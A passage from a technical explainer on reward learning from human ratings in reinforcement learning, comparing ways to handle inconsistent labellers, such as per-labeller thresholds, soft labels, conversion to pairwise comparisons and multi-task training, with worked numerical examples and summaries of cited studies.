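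where *q* is the segment's quality and *s* is the size of the random error. Suppose *s* is 5 and the strict labeller gives run A, with a quality of 65, a rating of 2. With the strict labeller's own boundaries, that rating had a probability of 0.68. With the lenient labeller's boundaries it would have had a probability of 0.006, and training would push A's return down to explain it.

The model needs a set of clips that several people have rated. If the strict labeller saw only A runs and the lenient one only B runs, their ratings alone could not show whether the labellers differed or the runs did. The model also has more to estimate, because five classes require four boundaries per labeller, or 28 for seven labellers. A simpler version uses four shared boundaries and shifts them all up or down by a single amount for each labeller. To allow for drift, the organiser could estimate a separate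 shift for each session and use reference clips to connect the sessions.

The model assigns each segment a single quality value, so if labellers rank the behaviour differently, it will treat part of their disagreement as random error.

The main studies of rating-based reinforcement learning have not tested this approach. White et al. and Kharyal et al. trained on one person's ratings at a time, and Wu et al. used simulated ratings.

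### Soft labels

A soft label spreads a rating over several classes. If six of ten people call a segment "ok" and four call it "good", the target is 0.6 for "ok" and 0.4 for "good". With RbRL's five equal classes and *k* = 30, this pulls the segment to about 0.58, just below the boundary between the two classes. A majority vote would label it "ok" and discard the four "good" ratings.

If the organiser already trains on all ten ratings separately, soft labels only rescale the loss. They are more useful when a segment has only one rating and the labeller says they hesitated between two classes. The organiser could also use hidden repeats to estimate how often labellers confuse neighbouring classes, and spread every rating across classes accordingly.

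Soft labels don't correct for strict or lenient labellers, because the mixture still depends on who rated the segment. They can also hide real disagreement between labellers. If half the labellers rate a fast, risky run "very good" and half rate it "very bad", the soft label pulls its return to the middle of the scale, even though none of them rated it there.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

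Another way to remove differences in strictness is to compare each labeller's ratings only with that labeller's other ratings. The lenient and strict labellers' ratings of the two runs both become "A is better than B", and the reward model can learn from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. This works even if one labeller uses a much narrower part of the scale than the other. To reduce the effect of drift, the organiser can compare only ratings from the same session.

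One careless rating can spoil many comparisons, as with the experts' ratings of paintings. If a labeller puts 20 segments in each of five classes, the ratings give 4,000 comparisons, excluding ties. Rating one of the "ok" segments "good" instead creates 19 unsupported wins over the other "ok" segments and turns its 20 losses to the "good" segments into ties. If the segments are split into five sessions of 20, with all classes equally common in each, comparing only within sessions reduces the 4,000 comparisons to 800.

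Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when comparisons of this kind should help. They study prompts with several answers, where each answer's numerical score is the sum of its own value and a shift that is the same for every answer to the prompt. One method fits the scores directly, and the other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt, which removes the shift. By analogy, a labeller who is strict one day could shift all their ratings from that session by the same amount.

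When the shifts are large, fitting differences should work better than fitting scores directly. The error bound for fitting scores includes a term for the shifts that does not disappear as the data grow, while the bound for differences has no such term. When the shifts are small, which method works better depends on the data. Differences use only the variation within each group, so estimating the group's average takes half of the information when a group has two ratings, but only a twentieth when it has 20.

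In their simulated experiment, most of the available examples for each situation had the same value for the one feature that affected the reward, so comparisons rarely showed its effect. With no shift, fitting scores directly was better. When informative comparisons were kept at a fixed low rate, fitting differences became better as the shift grew. A similar problem would arise if one labeller rated only terrible clips and another only excellent ones, because comparisons within each labeller's ratings would give almost no information about the difference between terrible and excellent behaviour.

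Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on language-model answers, using three existing reward models to score 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They measured regret, the gap in score between the best answer and the one the trained model chose. Fitting differences gave significantly lower regret with 64 or more scored answers per prompt, and reduced it by 9.7% to 24.0% with 512. Because no people rated the answers, the experiment doesn't test human inconsistency. The results also suggest that converting ratings into comparisons may bring little benefit when each group of ratings is small.

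Lee and colleagues point out that when Christiano and colleagues compared training on preferences with fitting numerical returns in Atari games, neither was consistently better.

If labellers give both ratings and comparisons, the organiser can use the comparisons to correct the ratings. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an AI model's judgments of robot videos. The model's scores from 1 to 5 contradicted its own comparisons for 20.15% of pairs. Averaging the scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, is similar to using soft labels and still left 20.46% of pairs in conflict.

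The correction changes the scores as little as possible while making them follow the order of the comparisons. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds this up to 3. The corrected scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

This removed every conflict from the training data, but only because the method assumes that the comparisons are right. The researchers justify this assumption with evidence that comparisons matched human judgments better than scores did. After training on the corrected data, their model's scores and comparisons still agreed only 71.90% of the time on new examples, compared with 57.26% for an earlier model. The new model had also trained on extra kinds of data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the correction.

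### Learning two tasks from the same ratings

Wu and colleagues extend RbRL by training the reward model to match a target number, calculated from the rating, as well as to predict the class. For a segment of 50 steps, their formula gives classes 0 to 4 targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62. The logarithm in the formula makes the gaps smaller between higher classes, so confusing the two lowest classes changes the target by 3.26, while confusing the two highest changes it by only 0.28. Mistakes about poor behaviour therefore matter much more, which may be a problem early in training, when most behaviour is poor.

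The method learns how much weight to give each task. A task with loss *L* contributes *L*/(2λ²) + ln λ to the total loss, where training adjusts λ. This is smallest when λ² equals *L*, so the weight settles at 1/(2*L*). If the loss is 1 for predicting classes and 4 for matching targets, the weights are 0.5 and 0.125. The task that fits the ratings worse gets less weight, but the method doesn't identify which individual ratings are wrong. Uneven pooling would still reverse the order of the A and B runs, with average targets of 4.07 for A and 4.12 for B.

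Wu and colleagues report that their method consistently beat RbRL on six simulated tasks, with two to six classes. All the ratings were simulated and error-free, so the tests show that the extra task can help with accurate labels, but not whether it helps with inconsistent ones. They used *k* = 30 for every number of classes. Rose and colleagues found that values near 1 usually worked better, so a lower *k* might have narrowed the gap.

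Evidence from human ratings of language-model answers doesn't show which of these methods is better either, because HelpSteer2 removed many of the inconsistent ratings before training its reward models.

To compare the methods, an organiser can keep the shared set of clips out of training and check how well each reward model orders them. This check is best done separately for each labeller, using only pairs of clips that the labeller rated differently. Strict and lenient labellers then count equally, and the organiser can see whether a reward model suits one group of labellers but not another.
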